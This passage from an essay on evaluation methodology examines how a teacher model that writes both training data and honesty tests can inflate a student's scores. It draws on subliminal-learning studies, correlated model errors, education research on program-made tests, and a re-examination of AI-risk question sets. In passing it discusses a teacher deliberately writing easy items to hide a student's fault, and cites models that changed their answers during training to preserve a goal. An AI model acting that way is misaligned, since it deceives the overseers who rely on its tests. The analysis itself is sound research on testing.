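A teacher can also pass on its tendencies when it only scores answers the student wrote. In Tang and Yen's version of this setup, Granite avoided harm in 42.5% of cases with the harm-avoiding scorer and 33.4% with the harm-accepting one. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, shifted a student's animal preferences using only a judge's choices between the student's own number lists. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, detected a similar effect in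 standard reinforcement learning in 17 of 48 combinations of model, method and animals, at a 5% false-discovery rate. The shifts were small, and they detected none when the judge came from a different model family.

These experiments show that a teacher's disposition can reach the student in ways that are hard to spot in the data. The teacher didn't also write the test in any of them, so they don't show how often test items written by that teacher would fail to detect the disposition.

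### Easy items written on purpose

A teacher might also try to hide a fault by writing items that it expects its student to pass. The evidence for this is indirect. Magistrali and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which a model changed its answers during training to preserve a goal, and their own results show that a biased judge can influence a student through very little information. But they prompted the judge to be biased and calculated its choices from the probability it assigned to each list, so the judge never decided to influence the student. Choosing between lists of numbers is also very different from planning a weak honesty test.

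The teacher can make items too easy without intending to. If the developer asks for scenes with clear-cut answers, the teacher will tend to leave out those where the honest reply has a downside or reasonable people disagree about it. The suite would be much the same if the teacher had made it easy on purpose, and in either case the developer has to check how hard the items are for models that the teacher did not train.

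### How often different models make the same mistakes

Two models can share faults even if neither trained the other, because they learned from much of the same public text or were trained with similar methods. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% if they had guessed at random. In another set, with 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more, as did more accurate models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

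Raw agreement can mislead, since two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over the questions. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree about 81.3% of the time by chance. If they agree 87% of the time, CAPA is about 0.3, where 0 means independence and 1 means complete agreement. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that CAPA rose with ability, even between models from different developers.

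The trend may not hold everywhere. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that programs from different models failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict, but that stronger models had more distinct failures than weaker ones. The benefit of combining models is still limited. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes research by Nogueira and colleagues in which a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had been independent. Combining copies of one model helps even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of forecasting agents built on the same model correlated at 0.68, so ten agents were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

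Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to pick pairs of models that share fewer errors. They estimated how different two models are by measuring how well a program could compress their answers together. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, their chance-corrected measure of shared wrong answers fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different. Even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would predict, but the excess was about half as large.

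How much agreement between models counts as excessive depends on which models and questions are compared and how independence is defined, as Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), for example, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 forecasting questions. These figures don't show that the models have a common defect, because any two sensible forecasters will be wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

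Jo's objection is weaker against the worry about tests. If the teacher and the student both misjudge the gearbox case, the student will pass, whether the models are unusually alike or the case is hard. A bigger limitation is that these studies use questions with known answers or outcomes, which honesty items often lack, so a developer can't assume that models share 42% or 60% of their mistakes about honesty.

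### What a pass and a fail are worth

An example shows how much shared faults can weaken a test. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 trained students, 200 have a serious honesty flaw. The suite passes or fails each student as a whole, and it wrongly fails 5% of the sound ones. If it catches 80% of the flawed students, 40 of them pass, along with 760 sound ones. A student that passes then has a 5% chance of being flawed, compared with 20% before the test.

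Now suppose the teacher's suite detects 80% of the student's flaws that the teacher does not share, but only 10% of those it does. If half of the flaws are shared, the suite detects 45% of all the flaws (the average of 80 and 10), and if 90% are shared, it detects 17%.

| Flaws shared with the teacher | Flaws detected | Chance of a flaw after a pass | Chance of a flaw after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
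| None | 80% | 5% | 80% |
| Half | 45% | 12.6% | 69% |
| 90% | 17% | 17.9% | 46% |

When 90% are shared, 166 flawed students pass along with the 760 sound ones, so a pass lowers the chance of a flaw only from 20% to 17.9%. A fail still raises it to 46%, because flawed students fail more than three times as often as sound ones.

The developer can make a fail more informative by having people read the failed replies and throw out the false alarms. If this cut the false alarm rate from 5% to 1%, a fail would mean an 81% chance of a flaw. The chance after a pass would barely move, from 17.9% to 17.3%, because reading failed replies can't reveal flaws in students that passed.

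### Which faults survive training

Training can produce a share as high as 90%. Suppose a student starts with 100 faults, and the teacher can recognise 50 of them. Training on the teacher's replies removes 45 of those 50 and none of the rest. The teacher can't recognise 50 of the 55 faults left, or 91%. The student is much better than before, but the teacher is now poorly suited to test it, because training has removed most of the faults the teacher could have found. The share grows as training removes more of the recognisable faults.

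A similar effect may explain part of the result in *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), where tests written by language models detected 69% of 29 real bugs from the history of Python projects and human-written tests detected 17.2%. The models had helpful context about the code, while the human tests were general-purpose. But bugs that make it into a project's history are often ones that its existing tests missed, which puts those tests at a disadvantage in any later comparison. A teacher has the same disadvantage when it tests its own student.

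The argument assumes that a fault survived because the teacher couldn't recognise it, but the training may instead have failed to remove a fault the teacher could recognise. The teacher's dialogues might show the assistant admitting to failed checks every time, yet the student may do so only in short conversations. A teacher that reads the long conversations can see the lapse. In the example with 100 faults, if training had removed only 20 of the 50 recognisable ones, the teacher couldn't recognise 50 of the remaining 80, or 62.5%. With the other figures unchanged, a pass would then leave a 14.4% chance of a flaw.

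Several findings support this more hopeful case. Checking a solution is often easier than producing one, and Goel and colleagues note that AI oversight has shown promise on tasks where this is true. The models in Konstantinou and colleagues' study caught some faults even when they wrote the tests after the faulty code. Tang and Yen gave their students further training aimed directly at avoiding harm. This raised harm avoidance, but the student of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less often than the student of the unmodified teacher.

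Students do not inherit every mistake. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones. These students correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that the weaker model got wrong but the stronger model could answer after training on correct labels. A student may therefore be more honest than its teacher in some cases, and may then lose marks under the teacher's marking rules.

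The developer can get some idea of which explanation fits by collecting dishonest replies found by users or human testers and having the teacher grade them. If the teacher passes most of them, it probably has the same mistaken norm as the student. If it marks most of them as dishonest, it can recognise the faults, and the training probably failed to remove them or never covered them. Its test suite could still have missed them, since a teacher may mark a misleading handover note as dishonest but never write a test item about handover notes.

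## Separating items tied to the training from independent ones

A developer that knows the teacher supplied both the training and the suite still has to find out how much this could raise the score. Education researchers have studied a similar problem for decades, because the people who design a teaching programme often also write the test that evaluates it. In a typical trial, one group of pupils follows the programme, another has ordinary lessons, and both take the same test at the end. Researchers report the result as an effect size, the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely pupils' scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of +0.45 means that the average pupil in the programme did better than about 67% of the other group.

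In *Measures Inherent to Treatments in Program Effectiveness Reviews*, Slavin and Madden call a measure treatment-inherent if it tests content that only the programme group learned in class, and treatment-independent if it tests content that both groups learned. They imagine a biology course in which children repeat classic experiments, such as Pasteur's disproof of spontaneous generation. On a test about historical experiments, these children would beat children who had never heard of those experiments, but this would prove only that they learned something from the course. A general science test would be fair to both groups but might miss what the course added.

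In another of their examples, pupils who study Latin score 2.0 standard deviations higher than other pupils on a Latin test but no higher on a test of English vocabulary. A reviewer who averaged the two results would get an effect of +1.0 standard deviations and might recommend Latin as a very effective way to teach English vocabulary.

A test can be treatment-inherent even if outsiders wrote it. For example, if a programme teaches algebra a year early, a standardised algebra test is unfair to pupils outside the programme until they have had algebra lessons too.

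### How much larger the effects are

Slavin and Madden took the versions current in February 2008 of three reports by the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government-funded service that reviews evidence on teaching programmes, and selected the studies with at least one treatment-inherent measure. In mathematics, the mean effect was +0.45 on treatment-inherent measures and -0.03 on independent ones. In reading, the means were +0.51 and +0.06.

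These averages come from few results, and only six in each subject were independent. One of the six in reading was -0.46. Without it, their mean would have been +0.17, which would still leave a large gap. Slavin and Madden also classified the measures themselves, using the rules of the Best Evidence Encyclopedia, a competing series of reviews to which Slavin contributed.

The -0.46 comes from a study by Mitchell and Fox (2001) of Daisy Quest, a computer program that trains young children to hear the separate sounds in words. Children who used Daisy Quest scored 0.85 standard deviations higher than children who used mathematics and drawing software. On the same measures, they scored 0.46 lower than children who learned the same skills from a schoolteacher. Whether a measure is treatment-inherent therefore depends on the comparison group as well as the test. If the developer shows that its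 student beats a model with no honesty training on the teacher's items, it has only made the kind of comparison that produced the +0.85.

Wolf and Harbatkin (2023) used much more of the Clearinghouse's data, 373 studies with 1,553 effect sizes according to a summary by EdCentral. They compared tests made by outsiders, which covered either a broad subject or a narrow part of one, with tests made by the programme's developer or the study's researchers. Effects were larger on tests whose makers might have a stake in the result, and they could not explain this by study quality, how schools delivered the programmes or the kinds of pupils. Within a single study, the gap was 0.24 to 0.32 standard deviations. Narrow content probably explains some of it, since even among outside tests the median effect was 0.17 on narrow tests and 0.10 on broad ones.

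They also concluded that the two kinds of measure capture only slightly overlapping things. They had corrected for measurement error, so unreliable tests probably don't fully explain the small overlap. If the same holds for honesty suites, the teacher's items and outside items would largely measure different things, and the developer couldn't get a fair score by subtracting a few points from the score on the teacher's items.

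### Whether a few items cause the gap

The developer's task would be easier if the advantage came from a few items that closely resemble the training, because it could delete them. Gilbert and Soland (2026), in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, investigated this using pupils' answers to individual items, which researchers seldom publish. Across 54 effects from 32 randomised trials, effects were 0.14 standard deviations larger on researcher-made tests than on independent ones. Accounting for how unevenly each programme had raised scores across the items of its test reduced the gap by only about 15%, to 0.12.

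In other analyses, uneven items account for more of the gap. In an earlier version of the same paper, with 45 effects from 30 studies, the gap fell from 0.24 to 0.15, although that analysis also accounted for whether the gains were mainly on easy or hard items. In *Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects Are Unduly Dependent on the Specific Outcome*, Halpin and Gilbert (2024) used a statistical model that separates a programme's effect on a skill from its effects on particular items, and the gap fell from 0.30 to about 0.15. In a project poster, *How Sensitive Are Treatment Effects to the Specific Outcome Measure Used?*, Halpin estimates that such item effects account for 68% of the gap.

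These analyses share much of their data, so the spread from 15% to 68% shows how sensitive the answer is to the method and the choice of trials. Few of the trials used both kinds of test, and some of the gap may reflect other differences between trials.

Deleting the items with the largest gains is therefore unreliable, and it can remove the wrong ones. In one vocabulary trial in Gilbert and Soland's data, the average gain was about half a standard deviation, but the gain on "settle", a word the programme reportedly did not teach directly, was more than three. Deletion can also miss items tied to the training. If training on the teacher's dialogues made all 1,000 honesty items easier by the same amount, no item would stand out, and the developer could mistake familiarity with the teacher for honesty.

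### The case for tests that match the teaching

Leaders of the What Works Clearinghouse defended averaging both kinds of measure by arguing that alignment between a test and a programme is a matter of degree, with no clear place to draw a line. Under this practice, Daisy Quest received the Clearinghouse's highest rating mostly because of treatment-inherent measures. Slavin and Madden reply that the line is usually easy to draw in practice, although reviewers sometimes have to discuss a difficult study. The Clearinghouse has since moved towards their position, and a later review protocol requires reviewers to assess whether measures of literacy, mathematics and general achievement are independent.

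A better defence of author-made tests is that independent tests can miss real learning. Francis, Kulesz and colleagues (2022) point out that researchers sometimes prefer their own tests because these seem more sensitive to the teaching, even when they do not match it too closely. Sims, Anders and colleagues recommend closely matched tests for experiments meant to test a theory, in *Experimental education research*. In large trials by two major funders, the 95% confidence interval (the range of effects compatible with the data) is typically 0.24 standard deviations wide. That is 2.4 times the typical effect on a broad test, so many trials can't distinguish a useful programme from a useless one.

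Rohrer and colleagues ran an experiment in 54 mathematics classes. Some classes practised one type of problem at a time and others practised a mixture. On a test that the researchers wrote to match the worksheets, pupils with mixed practice scored 0.83 standard deviations higher. Slavin and Madden's rules would allow this test because both groups practised the same content. Evidence for ESSA, a website that rates programmes under a US education law, would exclude it because the site's *Standards and Procedures* (2024) rules out every test made by a study's researchers or the programme's developers.

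A developer that is still adjusting its training has the same reason to use matched items. If the student doesn't improve even on the teacher's own business-plan scenes, the dialogues have failed, and a broader suite might take longer to reveal this. Slavin and Madden accept treatment-inherent measures for developing a programme. They object to using such measures to tell schools which programmes work, and a developer that announces an honesty score to customers does something similar.

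### Rules for sorting a teacher's items

The Best Evidence Encyclopedia uses four rules to sort measures, and a developer can adapt them to sort test items. Suppose the developer wants to show that training on the 20,000 dialogues made the student more honest, so it compares the student with a copy saved just before that training.

1. If the dialogues covered the situation in an item, the item is tied to the training, whoever wrote it. The original rule treats every measure of a skill that only the programme group learned as treatment-inherent.
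2. Otherwise, an item is independent if someone with no part in the training wrote both the scene and the marking rule. In the original, this rule covers standardised tests and others that neither the developer nor the experimenter made.
3. If the teacher wrote the scene or the marking rule, the item is independent only when both models had the same training content. The original makes the same exception for groups that learn the same content by different methods.
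4. If the dialogues gave the student extensive practice with an unusual reply format that the other model never practised, any item in that format is tied. The original rule gives computer-adaptive testing, in which the computer chooses each question according to the pupil's earlier answers, as an example of such a format.

The hardest part is deciding what counts as one situation. If "honesty" is a single situation, the dialogues covered it and every honesty item is tied to the training, including those written by outsiders. If each exact conversation is a separate situation, almost nothing is tied. A reasonable middle course is to define situations by task, which has some support from the earlier finding that misbehaviour carried over more strongly to the same task than to the same subject. A bakery owner's plan and a gym owner's plan would then count as one situation, and helping the bakery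 owner write to a landlord would count as another. The Clearinghouse's leaders were right that such a line is partly arbitrary, so the developer should set it before seeing the scores.

Here are the rules applied to six invented items:

| Item | Author of scene | Author of marking rule | Covered by the dialogues? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bakery owner hopes for praise of an unrealistic sales forecast | Teacher | Teacher | Often | Tied (rule 1) |
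| A hurried manager asks whether code is ready after two checks have failed | Outside programmer | Outside programmer | Often | Tied (rule 1) |
| The assistant writes a handover note after one step has failed | Teacher | Teacher | Almost never | Tied (rule 3) |
| A buyer asks a car dealer's assistant about a car with a rebuilt gearbox | Consumer lawyer | Consumer lawyer | Never | Independent (rule 2) |
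| A patient asks what an unclear test result means | Doctor | Teacher | Never | Tied (rule 3) |
| A charity wants a summary of incomplete accounts, set out as "done", "not done" and "not checked" | Accountant | Accountant | Situation never, format often | Tied (rule 4) |

An outside programmer wrote the item about the hurried manager, but the student has practised admitting to failed checks and the earlier copy has not. In this respect the item is like the standardised algebra test for pupils who learned algebra early. The developer could make the patient item independent by asking the doctor to write the marking rule as well. The accountant's item would also be independent if the assistant could reply in ordinary prose.

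The verdict on the handover note is the most debatable. The student has hardly practised such notes, so a pass may well reflect something it learned more generally. But the teacher's wording and its view of what needs disclosing appear in all the dialogues, and the developer can't tell whether these helped the student pass.

Whether an item counts as independent depends on the comparison, as it did for Daisy Quest. If the developer trains two different base models on the same 20,000 dialogues and compares them with each other, all six items count as independent. A mistaken marking rule could still pass misleading replies from both models.

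When the developer compares the student with the earlier copy, all 1,000 items in the original suite are tied to the training, because the teacher wrote them and only the student trained on the dialogues. Suppose the developer adds 200 independent items. The earlier copy passes 70% of each set, while the student passes 96% of the teacher's items and 74% of the independent ones. The pass rate on the combined suite rises from 70% to 92%, but the gain on the independent items is only four percentage points. Slavin and Madden recommend that reviews leave out treatment-inherent measures or at least report them separately. Here, customers could see from separate results how little of the gain extends beyond the teacher's items.

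### Where the comparison with schools fails

School trials compare groups of pupils, and researchers exclude treatment-inherent measures mainly because they are unfair to the group that never learned the content. A claim that a student model is honest is about that model's absolute level of honesty, so there may be no comparison group to treat unfairly. A lifeguard course should test the rescues it taught, even though people who never took the course would fail. Likewise, if many users will ask the assistant about business plans, a test of its honesty should include them, even if they came up often in training. The developer then needs to know whether the student is honest about real plans as well as those the teacher invented.

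The student may also improve a lot and still be far from honest. If its pass rate on independent items rose from 40% to 70%, the training would have worked well by the standards of a school trial, but the student would still fail three items in ten. If both the student and its earlier copy passed 99%, the trial would show no effect of training, but the score could still be good evidence of how the student behaves on items of that kind.

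The effect sizes from schools can't serve as a correction either. They depend on how widely pupils' scores vary, and a single model has no such spread, so a gap of 0.45 standard deviations among schoolchildren doesn't convert into a number of items on the honesty suite. The school studies give the developer reason to expect higher scores on the teacher's items, but the developer has to measure the size of that advantage on models.

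A trial also includes many pupils, and researchers usually randomly choose which classes or schools get the programme, so they can estimate how much of a difference is due to chance. A training run produces only one student model. Testing that model on 1,000 items gives a more precise estimate of its pass rate, but does not show whether another run on the same dialogues would produce an equally honest model. To find out, the developer would have to repeat the training several times.

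Researchers can usually ask schools what the comparison pupils learned, but a developer that compares its student with a competitor's model often can't find out what that model's training covered. The developer then can't confidently apply the rules about shared content and practised formats, so it should list the affected items as unclassified instead of counting them as independent.

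## Checking what the suite covers and what it leaves out

An item can be independent of the training and still add nothing to what the suite covers. If outside programmers wrote 200 new items, all about failed checks, the developer would have independent evidence about one situation and none about the others. To see what is missing, the developer needs a list of what the suite should cover, which test makers call a blueprint. It divides the property being tested into parts and sets how many items each part should get.

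A test's blueprint comes before its items. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (Sommer and Arendasy, 2025) describes how developers of a traditional test define the trait and choose an item format, and subject experts then specify the content, before anyone writes a question. Someone who draws up the categories afterwards will tend to base them on the existing items, and then there will be no empty categories to show what the suite leaves out.

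This small blueprint for honesty combines four situations, three kinds of pressure on the assistant and two levels of stakes, for a total of 24 cells. Stakes are high when a misled person could lose their health, home or a lot of money. The numbers are invented counts of the teacher's 1,000 items, with low stakes before the slash and high stakes after.

| Situation | User wants good news | Someone is in a hurry | Operator profits from silence |
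|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a user's plan or work | 310 / 60 | 70 / 10 | 0 / 0 |
| Reporting on the assistant's own work | 90 / 20 | 260 / 40 | 0 / 0 |
| Answering a customer's question | 40 / 10 | 30 / 0 | 50 / 10 |
| Leaving a note for another AI agent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Eleven of the 24 cells are empty, while two cells together hold 570 items. This is construct underrepresentation in Messick's sense. The student's 96% score doesn't reflect this gap, because none of the items behind it involve notes to other agents. Cells with few items are also a problem, because even if the student passed all ten items in a cell, its true failure rate there could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

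The counts also determine how much each kind of situation contributes to the overall score. Suppose 30 of the student's 40 failures are among the 60 items in which the operator profits from silence. If a quarter of the student's real conversations were of this kind, the same pass rates would give an overall score of about 87% instead of 96%.

Some cells may be empty for a good reason. An assistant that never deals with customers doesn't need items about them. The developer should rule out such cells, and write down why, before seeing any items.

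The teacher should not write the blueprint, because it would probably leave out the same things from the blueprint as from the items. A teacher that almost never writes about handover notes might omit the bottom row entirely. The table would then have 18 cells, only five of them empty, and a few hundred more items would make it look complete. A teacher that counts silence about a rebuilt gearbox as honest might not list the operator's profit as a pressure. Better sources are user complaints, reports of past incidents, and people who know the setting, such as the consumer lawyer and the doctor from the earlier examples. Once those people have drafted the blueprint, the teacher can safely suggest additions, since an unnecessary row does little harm.

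### Templates and language models as item writers

Filling a blueprint by hand is expensive. Gierl and Lai (2013), in *Using Automated Processes to Generate Test Items*, cite an estimate of $1,500 to $2,500 per usable exam question, or $3 million to $5 million for a bank of 2,000. They describe a cheaper method called automatic item generation. Specialists write a template with slots, called an item model, and list what may go into each slot. A computer program then combines the entries into hundreds or thousands of items.

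The main example comes from a medical licensing exam. The template describes a patient who may have a hernia, with slots for age, gender, pain, location, how suddenly the problem began, physical exam findings and white blood cell count. The slots depend on one another, because a change in the findings can change the correct treatment. The specialists must therefore specify which combinations make sense and which answer goes with each.

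An honesty template might describe an assistant that has finished a task with some failed checks, and a manager in a hurry who wants to know whether the work is ready. With ten tasks, four possible counts of failed checks, five kinds of manager and five reasons for the hurry, the template would yield 1,000 items. All of them would fall into the same row and column of the grid, and so into two cells at most. Gierl and Lai report that test developers disparagingly call items like these "clones" or "Franken-items".

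Research on people who retake tests suggests that changing only a test's surface details makes little difference. In Sommer and Arendasy's review, scores rose by an effect size of 0.37 to 0.42 when people took the identical test again, and by 0.22 to 0.23 when they took a different version. But if the new version differed only in surface details, the gain was often almost as large as on the identical test. Likewise, if a student model was trained on examples about bakery owners who want praise, testing it on gym owners instead may barely change its score.

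With a language model, the developer can describe a cell in a few sentences, without a template, and ask for forty scenes, which will differ in plot as well as in names. But the developer loses some control over the answer key. Sommer and Arendasy report that model-written questions often have more than one correct answer even when the instructions are elaborate, a fault that template-based questions in the same comparisons did not have. They conclude that experts must review and correct model-written questions before real test-takers try them in a pilot.

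### What reviews and pilots have found

The largest recent trial offers encouraging evidence about the quality of model-written questions. For *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025), Isley, Gilbert and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini write questions from the materials of individual college courses, criticise its own drafts and try again. About 1,200 students in 71 classes took the resulting exams, while nearly 500 in 20 statistics classes took expert-written questions from a standardised exam. The model's questions were somewhat easier on average but separated stronger from weaker students more sharply. However, the researchers did not assign the exams at random, and they had expert questions for statistics only.

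Results from medical exams are more mixed. *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education* reports a test of 159 medical students in which 56% of the model's questions discriminated too weakly between stronger and weaker students to be acceptable, compared with 26% of the human-written ones. On three of the model's questions, weaker students did better than stronger ones. *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education* compares the two kinds of questions within a high-stakes exam, where the model's were clearly easier but discriminated about as well as those by human experts.

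Rates of expert rejection vary even more. In the projects that Sommer and Arendasy review, experts kept 454 of 789 model-written reading exercises in one project and 99% of the listening exercises in another. In a third, experts accepted about 63% of pharmacy questions with little or no revision, but the pilot then showed that many of these were faulty.

*Automated item evaluation* (Maeda and Lu, 2026) provides a baseline for these figures. The testing programme had permanently rejected 34% of 52,759 English and mathematics items for US state tests, for reasons ranging from poor statistics to bias. It rejected 14% of all the items before pupils saw them and the other 20% during or after a trial with pupils, so a developer that relies only on reading the items should expect to miss many bad ones.

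Maeda and Lu also trained a model to predict rejection from an item's text. It caught 64% of the rejected items and wrongly flagged 19% of the good ones, but it did poorly on items that people had rejected for bias or unfairness. Faults in honesty items are probably more like bias and unfairness than like arithmetic errors, since finding them depends on judging how people should treat one another. Asking a general-purpose model to judge the items isn't a reliable substitute either. *Small, Private Language Models as Teammates for Educational Assessment Design* (Jaldi, Saini and colleagues, 2026) found that model judges rated questions inconsistently and with systematic bias compared with experts.

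Human raters also have weaknesses. In *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items* (2024), Säuberli and Clematide had six people rate questions about German news articles. GPT-4's questions received more perfect ratings than the human-written ones, yet the raters could more often guess the answers without reading the article. This was partly because the models' questions were less varied. They included fewer ones about the text itself, such as what it is about, and the answers to those are hard to guess.

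### Whether items reach their cells and stay there

Models often write good items of the wrong kind, so a developer who asks the teacher for forty items in every cell and receives 960 may still have cells with too few. In *Automatic Generation of Inference Making Questions for Reading Comprehension Assessments*, Ma, Flor and Wang (2025) asked GPT-4o for questions that test particular kinds of inference, such as working out what a pronoun refers to in order to connect two sentences. Of 357 questions, 93.8% were good enough to use in schools, but only 42.6% tested the kind of inference requested.

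People therefore have to sort the finished items into cells without seeing what the teacher was asked for. This is feasible if the cells are clearly defined. In Ma and colleagues' study, two of the researchers independently sorted 192 expert-written questions by type and agreed on 86% of them. An item about a customer in a hurry may contain no reason to lie, in which case it belongs in none of the 24 cells.

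Automatic screening can also empty a cell after the teacher has filled it. In *What Reaches Expert Review?*, Brooks (2026) had two models write 32,000 items for a personality questionnaire, spread evenly over 20 cells. Software then converted each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and removed items that were redundant or didn't fit stably into a group. One screening method left 119 of 1,596 cells empty with one embedding model and 27 of 1,600 with another. Sometimes the remaining items matched the intended categories more neatly even though one category had disappeared.

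Different sets of items can fill every cell. Brooks assembled 40-item questionnaires under a lenient selection rule, using different embedding models. Every version had items in every cell, but two versions typically shared only six items. Nobody answered these questionnaires, so the study does not show whether people would score differently on them. A developer that screens out near-duplicates should at least count the cells again afterwards and have people read a sample of what the software removed.

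### Models that answer well and models that write well

In an older experiment, *From Test-Taking to Test-Making*, Roemmele and Gordon (2024) tested whether a model that does well on a test also writes good items for it. They used COPA, a benchmark of everyday cause and effect. In one item, a girl received a trophy, and the model must choose whether the more likely cause is that she won a spelling bee or made a new friend. Eleven open models answered the original benchmark and then wrote new items in the same style. Roemmele and Gordon counted an item as valid if an expert and two other raters all agreed with the answer the model intended.

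Models that answered the benchmark better also wrote more valid items, with a rank correlation of .87. The best, Llama 2 70B, wrote valid items only about 46% of the time, and the worst did so 10% of the time. These models are long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

In the same study, Llama 2 70B chose the intended answer on 86% of its own items, but only 46% of those items were valid, so it must have agreed with itself on most of the invalid ones. Likewise, a teacher that gives the intended answer to all 1,000 of its honesty items has shown only that it is consistent. The correlation also doesn't carry over directly to alignment, because a model could be good at recognising honest replies without being honest itself.

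### The 2024 re-examination of the Perez items

The best direct evidence about coverage in alignment tests comes from the collection that Perez and colleagues published. In 2024, researchers re-examined 24,500 of its multiple-choice questions, which cover 16 topics in AI risk, such as a desire for power or survival. People wrote about a third of these questions, and models wrote the rest. One question is whether the AI will ever be advanced enough to check its own code without human help, and answering yes counts as a sign of power-seeking.

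If both sets of questions measured the same tendencies equally well, a model should give similar results on each. GPT-3.5's results differed by an average of 14 percentage points between the human-written and model-written questions, and Claude 3 Haiku's by 23. The largest gap was in power-seeking, where Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. A developer's conclusion about whether Haiku tends to seek power could therefore depend on which set it used.

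The power-seeking figure may be wrong, because the researchers also found that the answer key was completely reversed in some categories, including this one, and it is unclear whether they corrected this before calculating the rates. If the 88% came from a reversed key, the true figure would be 12%, and the gap would be 13 points in the opposite direction. The average differences are harder to dismiss, since nearly all 16 categories showed a statistically significant gap.

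The researchers then compared the human-written and model-written questions by computing an embedding for each power-seeking question and reducing it to a point in two dimensions. A straight line could separate the two groups with 99% accuracy, although the researchers had trouble telling them apart when they read a random sample. A language model asked to describe the difference listed formality, readability, real-world context and topics such as politics. Layout may also have contributed, because only the human-written questions followed a fixed format. The researchers doubt that separability is a good measure.

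The human-written questions are not automatically the correct standard. GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, rated the model-written questions 8.1 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.5 for the examples that Perez and colleagues had written to guide the models and 7.2 for the remaining human-written questions. To reduce favouritism, the researchers chose a judge from a different family than the model that wrote the questions. But some model-written items had obvious faults, such as answer options with hints attached, missing questions, and duplicates that appeared ten times or more.

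The original model-written questions came from a 2022 Claude model, so the researchers had a newer model write replacements. The gap in answers narrowed to 2 or 3 points, and the accuracy of the dividing line fell to 70%, but only after the researchers extracted the common topics from the human-written questions and instructed the model to write about those. The newer model alone was not enough, which suggests that part of the original gap came from the choice of topics.

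This supports taking the blueprint from a source other than the teacher, but it also shows a limit of comparing two suites. Once the new questions used the human topics, the two sets could agree closely and still have the same omissions. The human-written questions didn't cover everything of interest either, so the researchers left those topics out of their final questions. The final questions showed no clear gain in variety. One measure of their spread rose by 2.9% on average, and another fell by 1%.

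The researchers also used a quick pilot that would suit the honesty suite. They instructed a model to answer each question in the most power-seeking way it could, then in the least. If the answer didn't change, the question was confusing or mislabelled, or the model had refused to answer, so they revised or discarded the question. In the honesty suite, a copy of the student could be instructed to deceive the hurried manager. If it does so and still passes the item, the marking rule is at fault.

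### Estimating how many kinds of failure remain unseen

A blueprint reveals gaps only in the categories people thought to include. To estimate how much everyone has missed, the developer can borrow capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and release them. If 80% of a later catch carry marks, the first catch was probably about 80% of all the fish in the lake.

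In place of fish, the developer counts types of failure, such as leaving a failed step out of a handover note or overstating how many checks passed. Suppose the teacher's suite finds 40 types in the student, a suite by an independent author finds 30, and 24 of these are the same. The teacher's suite found 24 of the independent author's 30 types, or 80%. If it found the same share of all types, there are 40 / 0.8 = 50. The general formula is:

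estimated total = (types found by suite A × types found by suite B) / types found by both

The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50 types. The two suites together found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different types, so about four remain unseen. Chance alone makes the estimate uncertain, and these counts are also compatible with a total of 55.

The formula assumes that a type found by one suite is no more likely than any other to appear in the second. This assumption fails when the suites' authors think alike. Suppose there are 80 types, and the two suites find 40 and 30 of them. Unrelated suites would share about 15. If the authors' similar ideas raise the overlap to 24, the formula estimates a total of 50. The suites have found 46 types between them, so the developer believes that four are unseen when there are 34.

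The error can be larger still without showing in the counts. Suppose there are 100 types, and 50 of them occur only in situations that neither author ever writes about. Of the other 50, the teacher's suite finds 80% and the independent suite finds 60%, and whether one suite finds a type does not affect whether the other does. The suites then find 40 and 30 types, with 24 in common, as before. The estimate is again 50, which is correct for the types these authors could find but leaves out the other 50.

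Some of this error remains even when the authors have nothing in common, because failures that happen in many conversations are easy for any suite to find and so enlarge the overlap, while both suites tend to miss rare ones. Authors with different specialities can cause the opposite error. If the independent author wrote mostly about medicine and shared only six types with the teacher, the formula would give 200. When the authors are two language models, or a model and people who have read its items, similar thinking is the more likely problem, so the developer should treat the estimate as a minimum.

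The result also depends on what counts as one type. The overlap will be high if "misleads a user about its work" is a single type, because nearly every suite will find it, but there will be almost no overlap if each exact lie is a separate type. People should therefore define the types and sort the failures without knowing which suite produced them. The method also needs enough failures. If a student fails in only three ways, adding or removing one type from the overlap changes the estimate drastically. The developer could pool the failures of several students to reduce this problem.

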